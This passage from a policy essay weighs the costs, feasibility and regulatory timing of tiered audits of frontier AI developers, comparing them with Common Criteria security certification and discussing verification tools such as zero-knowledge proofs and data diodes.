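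But an agreement might not need the whole of AAL-4. The two governments could limit only the size of training runs, or ban training for particular dangerous abilities. Inspectors would then need to examine the chips and the records of their use very deeply, but could ignore most of what an AAL-4 audit covers, such as the company's safety culture and its protections for ordinary users. The result would be more like the certificate for a data diode, which covers one narrow claim in great depth. Demand from treaties could therefore lead to the techniques of AAL-4 being developed without many AAL-4 audits taking place.

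Arms control negotiators have faced the same conflict between openness and secrecy, and have sometimes had to wait for engineers to invent a way to reassure the other side without revealing secrets.

### The fee is a small part of the cost

Cost explains much of why EAL7 is rare, at least for ordinary products, but the audit fee can't explain why no leading AI developer has gone beyond roughly AAL-2. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026. A fee of $5 million a year, in line with the "several million" that Brundage and colleagues estimate, would be about 0.01% of that.

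The developer's own engineering would cost more. If the formally verified logging software that AAL-4 requires had 100,000 lines (an invented figure), proving it correct at seL4's cost of $230 to $700 per line would cost $23 million to $70 million. That is still at most 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue, and several developers could share the cost because the software would be open source.

Delay could easily cost more than the fee. If a new model would bring in 5% of that revenue, each day an auditor holds up its release would cost Anthropic about $6.4 million. The company would recover some of this later, but a rival might win over some of its customers in the meantime. Developers will therefore probably object less to auditors who work alongside them all year than to auditors who have to approve each release.

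The risk of exposing secrets is probably the biggest drawback for developers, and the hardest to quantify. A leaked training method could let a competitor catch up by months. The reported disputes between the two companies and their evaluators in autumn 2026 were about access and publication, not fees.

### What money cannot buy yet

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible. A developer could hire a licensed laboratory within a week to pursue an EAL7 certificate, but would find nobody able to carry out an AAL-4 audit. The absence of AAL-4 audits is therefore weak evidence of what developers would choose if these audits were available.

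Auditing AI developers is difficult partly because small actions can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors have to rule out such events even though they cannot watch everything.

Researchers are working on several tools for this:

- A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could publish a mathematical fingerprint of its audited model, and later prove that an answer came from that model without showing the weights to anyone. For large models, these proofs still take far too much computing power.
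- Data diodes could send a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre, enough to show that its chips are running an audited model and not training a new one.
- Auditors may be able to detect a changed model from its answers alone. It is unclear how reliable this is, and there has been little research on whether it would also reveal other changes, such as new hidden instructions to the model.

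Much of this work needs funding before anyone requires the result. Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and AI companies to pay for the research. A trial of AAL-3 is a much easier first step for a company than a full audit, because the company could take part without promising to keep the auditors afterwards.

### Where the comparison with certification breaks down

Developers seek the level of certification that somebody requires, and this seems to carry over to AI audits. So far, nobody requires AAL-3 or AAL-4 from AI developers. In several other ways, AI audits differ enough from Common Criteria certification that its record is a poor guide.

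There are very few AI developers. Six companies signed the accord, while the Common Criteria list has 1,786 current certificates. One law, or one agreement among the leading companies, could bring nearly all developers to a given level at once. One or two executives' decisions also matter far more than they would in a large market, so statistical patterns from certification may not apply.

Outsiders would also notice which developers had not passed the audit. Economists' argument that good sellers will disclose everything fails for most security products, partly because buyers have never heard of EAL7. But journalists, legislators and rival companies watch every frontier AI developer closely. If three developers passed an AAL-3 audit, people would ask the others why they had not. The others could reply that they were protecting their secrets, but that would sound less convincing once three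 competitors had passed the audit and kept their own secrets safe.

The extra assurance from the highest AI audit levels is also worth more than the extra assurance from moving from EAL6 to EAL7. AAL-3 and AAL-4 address whether the company is hiding something, which the lower levels leave open, so an AAL-2 audit does little to reassure someone who doubts a developer's honesty.

Certification is easier than AAL-4 in one respect. The maker of a product that doesn't change can go five years before having it certified again, while a developer that reaches AAL-4 has to keep paying for the audit and tolerating it.

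Finally, much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who are neither customers nor investors, which gives legislators a stronger reason to act than they have for a database or a firewall. Suppose AAL-3 costs a developer and society $5 million a year more than AAL-2. To justify that cost, it would have to make a $1 billion disaster, the lowest property loss that Illinois treats as catastrophic, half a percentage point less likely each year. If delay and engineering raised the extra cost to $50 million, the reduction would have to be five percentage points, which is a lot to expect from an audit. At that same cost, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough for a $100 billion disaster. The case for the higher levels therefore depends heavily on how bad one thinks an AI disaster could be, and people who study AI disagree widely about that.

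### Should governments require a high level early?

Those who want an early requirement can argue that safety rules usually follow disasters. The United States required approval of new medicines only after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and an AI disaster could be much larger. Aviation is a more encouraging example, because leaders of the American industry supported federal certification in the 1920s. They thought too few people would fly without it.

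An early requirement would also give companies time to prepare. Building tamper-evident records into a new data centre is cheaper than adding them later, just as a product aimed at EAL5 or above needs the right design from the start. And if every developer has to accept the same audit, careful developers do not fall behind the others by accepting it.

Smaller companies might suffer, since much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. The Illinois threshold partly solves this. For the smallest company it covers, with $500 million in revenue, a $5 million fee would be 1% of revenue, a hundred times Anthropic's share. That is unpleasant but bearable, though the engineering could cost several times as much. A law could exempt companies below the threshold or require less of them, but a small company with a very capable model may be as dangerous as a large one. Thresholds based on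 what the models can do would make more sense than ones based on revenue alone, but capabilities are harder to measure.

A more serious objection is that rules encourage box-ticking. Once a rule fixes what auditors must check, companies will work on passing those checks. The checks can also go out of date, because AI changes within months while official standards often take years to update. Brundage and colleagues answer that the rules should state general goals and leave the methods to auditors. They also propose an oversight body like the one Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of US listed companies. The body could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access, and it could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that miss too much. This would probably help, but only if the body used its powers.

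There are also too few auditors. METR, which has contributed to the scrutiny of both Anthropic and OpenAI, is small, as are most of the other experienced groups. A sudden requirement would encourage inexperienced firms to sell quick audits, and there could be a shortage of assessors, as there was in the defence department's certification programme. It is hard to build up the supply of auditors in advance because there are so few clients. An auditor that did only AAL-2 audits, for all six signatories of the accord and at the same fee, would receive about 17% of its income from each, which is still above the usual limits on income from a single client in other professions.

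Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. A small nonprofit could not afford a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report, so it might refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Nobody can currently perform an AAL-4 audit, so a law that required one now would force the government to either waive the rule or stop companies from developing frontier AI. People who want a halt could argue for one directly. A law could instead require AAL-2 soon, fund trials of AAL-3, and raise the required level when AI systems reach specified capabilities. Auditors and engineers could then plan ahead, provided that companies believe the government will keep to the schedule. Companies have reason to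 doubt that it will, because the defence department's programme was suspended four months before its main deadline.
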